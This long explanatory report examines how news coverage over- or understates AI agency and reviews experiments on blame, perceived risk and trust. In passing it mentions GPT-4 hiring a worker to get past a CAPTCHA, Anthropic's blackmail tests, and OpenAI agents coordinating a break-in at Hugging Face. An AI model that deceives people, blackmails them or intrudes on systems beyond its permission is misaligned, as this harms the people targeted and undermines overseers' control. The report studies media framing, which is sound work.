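The list doesn't show how common each pitfall is. Kapoor later named attributing agency to AI among the most frequent, on a slide in CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. The rule against attributing agency is also dated. A reporter who wrote in 2022 that software would soon carry out long tasks unsupervised would have broken the rule and been right. In 2026, an editor who applies it strictly would cut the accurate statement that Claude spent eleven days formalising Fermat's Last Theorem with almost no human help.

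### Corrections

Copies of a story often outlive its correction, as happened with the "robot-made Rembrandt" headline, the drone story and TechSpot's report on Waymo.

Higgins asserts that the damage from the first Hugging Face stories "is already done", but he does not measure it. To do so, a researcher would need to know how many people read both a false story and its correction, and whether the correction changed their minds. Counting the readers of each separately would not be enough, because they may be different people. If 100,000 people read the story, 50,000 read the correction, and only 5,000 read both, then 95% of the story's readers never saw the correction.

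Rebuttals need the same checking as the stories they rebut, because a correction can also go too far. Higgins wrote that the OpenAI agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do", but they had no such instruction. Higgins's account therefore understated what happened, whereas the congressman's had overstated it.

### Why the stories go wrong

Company marketing is the most obvious explanation. The health studies are the best evidence for it, because most of the exaggeration they found was already in the press releases. Obvious's motto about the Belamy portrait and Sakana's description of its paper as "fully AI-generated" also came from the makers themselves. But marketing can't explain stories that give the machine too little credit. No company had a motive to plant the reports that people in the Philippines were driving Waymo's cars, or the story that 700 people posed as a chatbot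 at Builder.ai, which the company's former engineers disputed.

Newsroom pressure explains those cases better. A reporter on a deadline who rewrites another outlet's article inherits its mistakes, whether or not they flatter the company. Brennen and colleagues found this habit in their interviews. Newsroom conventions also explain most of the North American caution that Piper and Pearman found. However, neither study followed a particular false claim from one outlet to the next.

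Researchers' vocabulary partly explains the wording of news stories, because verbs that usually describe people are almost as common in abstracts as in news. Some of the AI professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed spoke of AI as a passive tool and others as something close to a mind, so a reporter could get either view from a well-informed source. Vocabulary does not explain why stories leave out hints, editors or remote staff.

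Evidence from health news suggests that stories don't need exaggeration to attract attention. Cautious press releases got as much coverage as bold ones, and Adams and colleagues cite a parallel study in which caveats made the researchers seem less certain without making readers less interested. Many people still blame readers' taste for the exaggeration. The 25 scholars interviewed in 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) thought that the media, science-fiction writers and big technology companies hype AI to attract attention. Those are opinions, but the health evidence has limits too, because coverage measures what editors choose, not what readers click on. AI may also be different, since adding "with editors' help" to "computer writes essay" removes more of the headline's appeal than changing "raises" to "may raise" does in a health headline.

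Researchers could separate these explanations for AI by repeating the 2014 method with an engineering record in place of the scientific paper. The Hugging Face transcripts, the published tests of OpenAI's mathematics and Anthropic's account of the Fermat project would all work as records. The researchers could list who did each step, then check the company's announcement, the first story, the headline and the copies against that list.

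### Advice to reporters, and tests of it

Most advice to reporters is to ask more questions. Garance Burke, a journalist who worked on the AI chapter of the Associated Press's style guide, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should ask whether a system works, where people use it and who makes money from it. Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen advise reporters to question the data and research a company's labour practices. They interviewed the researcher Abeba Birhane. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes her warning that reporters who repeat what a model's producer tells them "end up becoming a PR machine themselves".

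The answers to these questions can show readers what people contributed only if they appear at the top of the story. "GPT-3 wrote eight essays and our editors made one from them" would have fitted in the Guardian's headline space, and "AI model disproves Erdős conjecture, and mathematicians check the proof" accurately describes what both the model and the mathematicians did. Putting the answers at the top also helps avoid understating the AI's part. "Waymo staff advise cars when the software asks" is no longer than a headline about secret drivers.

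Such changes may not work, since the common advice to avoid human verbs did poorly in one test. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American readers seven or eight pages of explanatory articles in one of two versions. Where one version stated that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Readers answered questions about AI before and after reading. Among the 718 readers of these articles whose answers the researchers kept, the wording made little or no difference to the views they reported. A separate group read articles warning of AI's dangers, and some of their views did shift, so one sitting was long enough for a text to have an effect.

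Half of those 718 readers read articles about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, where the edit changed more than verbs. "Smart engines which make predictions" became "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions". The edit added companies to the sentence but did not noticeably change how much responsibility readers assigned to developers or to the AI. The experiment covered a single session, so repeated exposure could still matter. The edited articles also mentioned companies only in general, without telling readers that a particular person had chosen the output or given the hint.

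The health trial tested a change at an earlier stage, the press release. It found that press officers can state limits without losing coverage, but about four in five stories left out the caveat even when the release included it. A headline is therefore a better place to say what people did than a sentence near the end. Researchers could combine the two experiments for AI by adding one line to a random half of a company's releases, listing who set the goal, who chose the output and who stepped in. They could then count how many headlines kept that information and ask readers which steps the machine had done.

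## What changes in perceived risk and blame when the story changes

A story that leaves out what people contributed could affect whom readers blame when something goes wrong, how dangerous they think AI is, and what they want governments to do. Psychologists test such effects by writing several versions of a story, giving each participant one at random, and comparing the answers. Random assignment spreads people with strong opinions about AI roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference between groups almost certainly comes from the story. Most participants in the experiments below were online volunteers who were paid a small fee and answered right after reading, so the results show first impressions rather than settled views.

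### Blame and credit

Doug Gillan of North Carolina State University, with Caleb Furlough and Thomas Stokes, showed 164 people stories about workplace accidents involving a person and a robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019). When the person was operating the robot, participants usually blamed the person. When the robot was autonomous and the person only monitored it, they "usually blamed the robot", according to NC State's announcement. The paper's abstract, which Inverse reprinted, makes a weaker claim. On average, participants gave an autonomous robot slightly less blame than the person, and a non-autonomous robot almost as little as the surroundings.

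Epstein and colleagues studied credit as well as blame, using stories modelled on the Belamy portrait. Participants read how such a picture is made and judged the software and four human roles. The artist trains the program, the curator picks the picture and takes it to auction, the technologist writes the learning algorithm, and the crowd are the people whose pictures the program learned from. Some participants read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and others that it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

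In the first study, everybody read the same account of the process. People who saw the software as more human-like than the typical participant did also gave it more responsibility, averaging 4.75 against 3.03. The link was stronger when the picture had led to a fine than when it had sold well. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers varied the account in the second study, describing the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist that acted independently.

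The size of such an effect is usually given as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Epstein and colleagues report *t*, a test statistic that grows with the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. With two groups of similar size, *d* is about 2*t*/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of participants. Judging from their tests, *N* was about 320.

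| Judgement | *t*, ignoring sign | Approximate *d* for the agent version compared with the tool version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | 2.59 | +0.29 |
| Responsibility of the artist | 3.38 | −0.38 |
| Responsibility of the technologist | 3.16 | +0.35 |
| Money for the artist (award or fine) | 5.37 | −0.60 |
| Money for the technologist (award or fine) | 4.38 | +0.49 |

The agent version moved responsibility and money from the person who used the system to the person who built it, whether the picture had earned a high price or a fine. Critics of human-like language had predicted that it would make everyone involved seem less responsible. In both versions, participants held the artist most accountable, then the curator, the technologist and the crowd. On this evidence, the early slogan from Obvious, the group that sold the portrait, that "creativity isn't only for humans" may have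 reduced the credit the public gave the group, whatever its effect on the price.

The experiment can't show which part of the story caused the shift, because the agent version changed both what the AI did and the words used to describe it. Epstein and colleagues point this out and suggest that later studies separate the two.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the method. About 160 participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

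| Who chose what | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Between the first and second rows, the AI's blame rose by 26 points and the user's fell by 37. Each change is about one standard deviation, based on the spread of answers in the researchers' first study, and much larger than the effects in the art experiment. Once the AI had chosen the crime, it made no difference whether the AI or the user had chosen the goal. The user in the last row had asked for neither the money nor the hacking and still got a blame score of 49. Some participants may think anyone who runs such a system shares the blame, or may have chosen the middle of the scale when they were unsure.

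Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack. Participants gave the person a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. They blamed the person more even when the story gave both the same freedom.

Adding characters to the story also changed how participants assigned blame. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. When the AI had chosen the crime, that split reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user did the same thing in both versions. A journalist who lists more parts of a system may therefore reduce the blame on a person without saying anything new about that person.

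Critics of the word "rogue" argue that it helps AI companies avoid responsibility for the 2026 break-ins. These experiments only partly support them. When the machine was more autonomous, people blamed its user less, but they held its maker more responsible in the art experiment and gave the maker scores similar to the AI's in the hacking one. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI both built and ran the agents. None of these experiments included a company in both roles, so they don't settle whether "rogue" would have helped OpenAI.

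Blame that readers place on a machine may also shift to others later. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping in which the caller used a cloned voice. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, its user and the AI system, and 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where the AI had received blame, depending on the calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. That range is too wide for a firm estimate, and the study had no comparison group that could still blame the AI the second time, so some jurors may have just changed their minds. But the result shows that removing the AI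 as an option doesn't automatically shift its share of the blame to the company.

### How dangerous AI seems

Blame concerns one event, but a news story might also change how people feel about AI as a whole. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants about a fictional assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems and looks things up.

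In the first experiment, each of 254 people read one of two lists of facts about Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted "completely independently from others in the world". One day a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and Corion turned itself on, dropped its calculations and read about wind and heat. In the other version, Corion could never turn itself on, and it stayed off until it had a new calculation to do. Everybody then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

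| What participants rated | *d* for the autonomous version |
|---|---|
| How autonomous Corion is | 3.20 |
| How far Corion can feel and sense | 1.30 |
| Whether AI in general deserves good treatment | 0.44 |
| Whether AI in general is harmful | 0.28 |
| Support for bans on some kinds of advanced AI | 0.12, which could be chance |

Perceived autonomy rose from 12 to 75 out of 100 (*d* = 3.20), so participants had clearly taken in the description. With an effect that large, a random reader of the autonomous version would give Corion a higher autonomy score than a random reader of the other version about 99% of the time. The difference in perceived harm was about half a point on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). For harm, the same comparison gives 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

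The effects shrink as the questions move away from Corion, which is reasonable, since one assistant's behaviour reveals much more about that assistant than about AI in general. The result in the second row is more surprising, because readers of the autonomous version rated Corion's capacity for feeling about 30 points higher even though that version did not mention feelings. Headlines that give a machine "a mind of its own" conflate autonomy with feeling, and readers apparently do the same without much prompting.

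Pauketat and colleagues repeated the autonomy test in two larger experiments, which also varied whether Corion had feelings. Autonomy raised perceived harm both times, but by less than in the first experiment, where *d* was 0.28. Their statistics imply a *d* of about 0.24 among 741 people and 0.11 among 1,451. The 0.11 may be nearer the truth than the 0.28 because the largest experiment gives the most precise estimate. However, the researchers had also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the last version, which may have weakened the message.

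Support for bans did not rise in any of the three samples, and in the largest the effect was almost exactly zero. That sample was probably large enough to detect a *d* much above 0.1. But the questions were about bans on things like "AI-enhanced humans" and AI with feelings, which have little to do with an assistant that switches itself on. People might have answered differently about a rule on unsupervised agents.

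Describing Corion as having feelings produced less consistent results. It raised perceived harm and support for bans in the second experiment, left perceived harm unchanged in the third and fourth, and slightly reduced support for bans in the third. Only autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers tested it.

An earlier study, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), examined how a robot's perceived autonomy affects the threat people feel to their safety, their resources and their sense of being human. According to Pauketat and colleagues, perceived autonomy increased all three kinds of threat, negative attitudes to robots and support for halting robotics research. The effect on support for halting research differs from the result for Corion. A robot's body may make it more frightening than an office assistant, and stopping robotics research is a more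 direct response to a robot than banning enhanced humans is to Corion.

A machine that seems human can also appear less risky. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. Each of its eight versions had either a human photograph or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a bot number, and either a friendly or a mechanical writing style. Participants who found the chatbot more human-like thought it more competent, and those who thought it more competent saw less risk in its advice.

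The data from Reani and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that human-likeness lowers perceived risk indirectly, through trust. Among people with the same level of trust, those who found the chatbot more human-like saw slightly more risk, and the overall correlation between the two was also slightly positive, at 0.10. The researchers randomly assigned the photographs, names and writing styles, but not people's impressions of them. The eight designs changed those impressions only a little and made no detectable difference to trust. The study also measured the perceived risk of losing money by following advice, not the risk that AI might harm society.

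### The same facts in different words

Hou and colleagues, whose articles covered either language models or recommendation systems, changed only the wording. In each plain version, they replaced verbs associated with humans, so that an AI was "producing" content instead of "crafting" it. They also presented the AI as a tool rather than an agent, as in "AI is being used to produce content". This second change makes the same contrast as the art experiment, but only through grammar.

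Participants answered questions on thirteen outcomes before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various mishaps, and gave their views on losing control of AI, AI replacing doctors and teachers, safety testing, and AI's effect on society. The researchers then compared how much each group's answers had changed.

When such a comparison finds no difference, either the wording has no effect or the experiment was too small to detect it. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish the two, so Hou and colleagues used the Bayes factor, which compares how well each possibility predicted the data:

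$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some effect})}$$

A value of 8 means the answers were eight times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of no effect at 8 in 9, or 89%. Hou and colleagues count values from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence for no effect and values above 10 as strong evidence. Values between 1/3 and 3 leave the question open. To calculate how probable the answers would be if the wording had an effect, researchers must say how large an effect they expect. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as small but meaningful.

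With the two technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen outcomes had values between 3.8 and 9.2 in favour of no effect. The thirteenth, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. This is moderate evidence of no effect across a wide range of questions. The evidence is weaker for the articles on language models alone, where seven outcomes favoured no effect and the rest were inconclusive. Changing the expected size of the effect made little difference to the overall results.

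The 97 people who read about AI's dangers were given an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.3 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence favoured no change in where they ranked users or developers for responsibility.

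The test may have missed another effect. People who read the warnings seem to have ended up more worried about control than the other readers. The questions about losing control were more alarming after the reading than before, and one of the later questions asked whether humans might be unable to turn AI off, so agreement fell in every group. It fell by 0.3 to 0.75 points among readers of the explanatory articles but by only 0.14 among readers of the warnings. Hou and colleagues looked only at the change among readers of the warnings and found it inconclusive.

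### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the versions changed | System | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the goal and the method | Invented AI | Blame moved by about one standard deviation |
| Epstein and colleagues | The AI's behaviour and the wording | Art software like the one behind the Belamy portrait | Credit and responsibility moved by 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Pauketat and colleagues | What the assistant could do unaided | Invented assistant | Perceived harm rose by 0.1 to 0.3, and support for bans did not change |
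| Hou and colleagues | The wording only | Language models and recommendation systems | Little or none |

The simplest explanation is that readers respond to the events a story reports, and hardly at all to its verbs. All the experiments that changed the facts found an effect, and the one that changed only the words did not. If this explanation is right, the AI's independent behaviour probably caused most of the effect in the art experiment, and describing the AI as human-like contributed little.

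However, the wording had little chance to affect answers about responsibility in Hou's study, because the questions already stated what the person did. In one, a student copies a wrong answer from an AI system. In another, a city employee passes on an inaccurate summary without noticing the errors. Participants could rank responsibility without relying on an article they had read earlier. Epstein and colleagues, by contrast, asked about the same process that their story described. Wording might matter more when readers have no other information about who did what, which is often the case with news.

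Familiarity could also explain part of the difference. Participants in Pauketat's study knew only the listed facts about Corion, while 89% of the people in Hou's study had used a chatbot. This probably helps explain why perceived autonomy changed so much there. It doesn't explain why perceived harm changed, because that question was about AI in general, which participants already knew. The readers of the warnings also changed their minds about a technology they had used.

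The effect also depends on what people are asked. Learning facts about one system greatly changed how people assigned blame for one event, but changed their general attitudes only slightly. But Hou and colleagues asked about both and found little change in either, so the type of question can't explain their result.

Their sample of 718 readers was also large enough to detect an effect as large as Corion's first one. An ordinary two-group comparison of that size would detect a *d* of 0.28 about 96% of the time, but a *d* of 0.11, as in Corion's last experiment, only about 29% of the time. The effect of wording could therefore be as large as the smallest effect of stated autonomy, and the difference between facts and words is less certain for general attitudes than for blame.

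Many of the autonomy claims in public stories are factual claims about who did the work, such as Christie's "entirely" or TechSpot's report of Waymo cars "switching control". This evidence suggests that such claims are more likely than human-like verbs to change whom readers blame.

### What the experiments have not tested

Carro and Lagnado came closest to measuring how readers respond to being told how much people did, and blame changed a great deal. But each of their versions described a different event. Somebody who orders a crime deserves more blame than somebody who asks for money, so participants were right to answer differently. None of these experiments tested how readers respond when a newspaper leaves out the part people played, which changes the account but not the event.

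Leaving out human involvement is also different from denying it. Pauketat and colleagues told one group that Corion acted independently and the other that it could not, but most news readers get neither statement. They read that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle, with no mention of the testers' money and hints. Some readers may assume that people were involved anyway, so adding the fact would change little for them, while others may assume that the machine managed alone.

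An experiment could use that CAPTCHA test as its single event. Half the readers would learn about the money and hints, and within each half some would read human-like verbs and others plain ones. This would separate the effects of the facts from those of the wording, as Epstein and colleagues proposed, and show whether either matters more when the other is missing. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. That is about 200 people per group for a *d* of 0.28 and about 1,300 for 0.11, so a study of general attitudes would have to be much larger than a study of blame.

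With real cases, researchers could also check whether readers end up with more accurate beliefs. Corion doesn't exist, so there is no correct answer to how dangerous it makes AI, but researchers could score readers' answers about the CAPTCHA test or the Hugging Face attack against the record. They could also test stories that understate autonomy, for example by telling some readers that the Hugging Face agents were "only following instructions". Leaving those readers less worried than the record justifies would be as much a failure as causing needless fear, but none of these experiments tested for this.

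None of these studies followed readers over months, so an effect of *d* = 0.1 from one story could fade by the next day or build up as people see similar claims.

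## Trust: relying too much, and losing confidence

People also act on what they believe about a machine's autonomy. A driver who thinks her car can steer itself may rely on it too much and read a text message on the motorway. Someone who hears that a computer miscalculated other people's benefits may decide not to apply for his own, and so give up help because of a mistake that a different machine made.

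### Cars that still need a driver

A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed while the driver supervises. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone to learn what they infer from the names carmakers give such systems (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names, picked at random, and gave no information about the carmaker or the system.

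IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four system names, the figure was 33% or lower. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance can't explain a gap of at least 15 percentage points. Six per cent thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

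Tesla disputed the findings and said its own research pointed the other way, according to Digital Trends. One weakness of the survey is that Autopilot was a famous name, so some people may have been recalling news about Tesla instead of guessing from the word.

In *Autonowashing*, Liza Dixon (2020) coined the term for claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. She modelled it on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. Autonowashing differs from AI washing because a carmaker can describe its software honestly and still mislead drivers about how much they must supervise it.

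Using a made-up name avoids the problem of reputation. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers trained 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car. They told half the system was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. They told the other half it was called "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups learned about the same real system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, and neither version of the training contained anything false or left out important safety information.

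The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe the car could detect a construction worker standing in the road, although all the training materials stated it could not. The participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. When the system switched itself off unexpectedly, drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 134 metres in five seconds. They also kept their hands off the wheel for longer, but that is less worrying, because Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving and the system uses a camera to check where the driver is looking.

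Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, report that most of the differences in expectations remained after the drive. The experiment can't separate the effects of the name and the training, because the two changed together. It does show that people can form different beliefs about the same machine after reading accurate accounts of it. Hou and colleagues found little or no effect when they replaced human verbs with plain ones, but the AAA researchers changed which facts came first, and their readers were about to drive the car.

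A driving system's name is a poor guide to how owners use it. In 2022 IIHS asked regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

| System | Thought hands-off driving was safe, knowing only the name (2018) | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| Super Cruise | 33% or lower | 53% |
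| ProPILOT Assist | 33% or lower | 12% |

The two columns come from surveys that asked different people different questions, so only the order within each column is worth comparing. Super Cruise had a less misleading name than Autopilot in the first survey, but its users were the most overconfident in the second, which IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes. Its hands-free design may have made users overconfident, or people who wanted to pay less attention may have bought it.

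Overconfidence can also grow without any misleading story. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, by the end drivers using the Pilot Assist system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

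Drivers may rely too much on a system partly because its dangerous mistakes are rare. Suppose a system makes one such mistake every 10,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 1,000 miles in a month has about a 90% chance of seeing none, so her experience suggests that she needn't watch. Reminders to pay attention don't necessarily help. In one study, many Tesla drivers quickly learned how long they had between reminders (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

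Seeing a mistake can have the opposite effect. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), several users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving said that an unexpected manoeuvre had made them more alert. One who had seen the car behave unpredictably at familiar junctions never fully trusted it and stayed ready to take over. Drivers' descriptions of their own attention are weaker evidence than footage from cameras in the car, but these accounts fit the arithmetic, since the drivers had seen the system go wrong.

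### When one system's failure counts against another

A news report can also make people rely on a system less. One woman interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) used some Autopilot features less because of a crash she had read about. Tesla had blamed the driver for choosing the shortest following distance. She thought drivers in her area needed that setting because other cars cut in front of anyone who left a longer gap.

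*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examines how far such a loss of confidence spreads. In its 13 studies, 3,724 participants typically read about a government agency's mistake, such as the state of Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32. In one version an algorithm had made the mistake, and in the other a person had. Participants then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make such mistakes in a different state. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

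Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are all much the same. In one study, participants rated algorithms as more alike than people (5.60 versus 4.46), and this accounted statistically for about 70% of the difference in expected errors. In another, the researchers told some participants that different contractors train each state's algorithm and that the algorithms have little in common. The gap between algorithm and person was 0.89 without this information and 0.19 with it, and the smaller gap could be due to chance.

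The belief was mostly mistaken for the systems in these studies, but it is more reasonable today. Many products now run on a few large language models, so two agencies that buy from different suppliers may be using the same model. A failure at one agency would then be good evidence about the other.

Another of the studies is directly relevant to hidden human work. Its participants all read about a mistake in Michigan and then judged a planned system in Ohio.

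| Who made the mistake in Michigan | Who would decide in Ohio | Expected likelihood of mistakes in Ohio (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | An algorithm | 5.39 |
| A person | A person | 4.60 |
| An algorithm | A person, with an algorithm's first calculation | 4.30 |

Adding a person to the Ohio system removed the extra suspicion. Participants may have thought, sensibly, that two checks catch more errors than one. The result suggests that a company could gain people's confidence by mentioning its staff, though firms that hide their staff presumably expect the opposite.

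The effects extend to what people say they would do. A group of 201 parents and parents-to-be rated how likely they were to apply for family benefits if they needed them, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). They averaged 3.97 if they had read about a faulty algorithm and their own state used one, and 2.93 if they had read about a failure by people and their own state had people decide. The expectation of errors explained only about 30% of that difference. Much of the rest may be dislike of having an algorithm decide, which people could have felt before they read about any failure.

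The 13 studies had no group that read about an agency that made no mistakes. They therefore show that after a failure, people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the failure reduced their confidence.

They also didn't measure trust before and after people learned that staff had been doing part of a machine's work, as many did about Amazon's Just Walk Out shops in 2024. Trust might rise because shoppers are reassured that somebody checks doubtful receipts, or fall because they resent that Amazon had said so little about it. Researchers could ask people to rate the accuracy of their bill and the honesty of the company, tell a random half about the staff, and ask everyone again. The two ratings might move in opposite directions, which a single question about trust wouldn't show.

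People can trust AI too much or too little when they assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study whose participants made this assumption. They concluded too much both from an AI's failure at tasks easy for humans and from its success at tasks hard for humans. This suggests, for example, that a reader who hears that a model disproved a famous conjecture may overestimate its ability to book a train ticket. A reader who sees it fail to book the ticket may doubt that it disproved the conjecture.

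### Experiments on wording

If human-like language makes people trust machines too much, descriptions with words such as "knows" and "decides" should win more trust than plain ones. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two drones, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product, all under 80 words. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language. They chose the product they would be more likely to trust, chose the one likely to give users better results, or answered both questions.

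Participants chose the product with the human-like description in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about their own trust and in 50.9% of 4,968 choices about other users. That many choices would have revealed an overall preference much larger than two or three points in either direction.

People preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but preferred the plain descriptions of drones in one of the two rounds. Five of the 32 pairwise comparisons were statistically significant by the usual test, and chance alone would produce one or two. Some of these preferences are therefore probably real, but the figures aren't enough to tell which.

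Participants' comments suggest that they were thinking about potential harm. Many distrusted both products and picked the less dangerous one, and one participant would sooner trust AI to transport goods than people. In this respect they reasoned well, because the stakes of a task are a better reason for caution than the verbs in its description.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about driving software. The label made no detectable difference to how much participants blamed the AI in three short scenarios, with averages of 3.50 and 3.52 out of 5. It also had no detectable effect on their confidence in driving with the software or their overall acceptance of it.

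Two of eight further questions did show an effect. Readers of the "trustworthy" guidelines were more inclined to think that the software would be easy to learn and that such technologies care about people's well-being. Even if a label has no effect, eight independent questions have about a one in three chance of producing at least one apparent effect. The result for ease of learning barely reached statistical significance and could easily be due to chance. The result for caring was much stronger, but that group had just read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have been repeating that wording.

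Neither study tested a false or one-sided claim about who does the work. Their results count against the idea that human-like words alone cause over-reliance, but they do not weaken the evidence from the AAA experiment.

### Hype and warranted trust

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for people's attitude to machines. As Dorsch and Deroy summarise the argument, to trust somebody is to expect goodwill or a response to moral reasons. Today's machines offer neither, so people can only rely on them, as they rely on a bridge. On this view, trust is properly directed at the people who build and run the machines. Others, including the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, reply that people live in relationships of trust from the start, and that these extend to machines before anyone reasons about it.

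The distinction is useful for machines that have human staff supporting them. A robotaxi passenger relies on the software to brake, but she also has to trust a remote agent to give a correct answer about a school bus, and the company to train that agent. If the company says little about its agents, she can't judge whether they deserve her trust. Deroy had earlier raised a related worry about the phrase "trustworthy AI", which governments, companies and universities use. People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard often, and this phrase also encourages them to treat a tool as if it had human capacities.

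Trust or reliance is warranted when there are good reasons to expect the machine or person to do what is needed. The outcome alone doesn't show whether it was warranted. A driver's reliance on AutonoDrive to spot construction workers is unwarranted even if she never encounters one.

Exaggeration makes trust less warranted because it gives people bad reasons for it. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype as exaggerating the positive side of science, openly or by implication, in a way that undermines the goals of communication in that context. Calling something hype therefore requires a judgement about what the communication is for. "Autopilot" may be a harmless boast if the aim is to make a car sound exciting, but it is hype if the aim is to help drivers decide when to watch the road. The AutonoDrive training would also be hype, although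 every sentence in it was accurate.

Her definition doesn't cover stories that understate what a machine can do, and these can also leave people without good reasons. A company that believes its agents only follow instructions may see no need to monitor them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend correcting both errors by describing particular capacities and the evidence for them. "It keeps to its lane on marked motorways but can't detect roadworks" tells a driver more than either "self-driving" or "just a tool".

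### What the 2026 polls can and cannot show

Americans are wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* was published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In its poll, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

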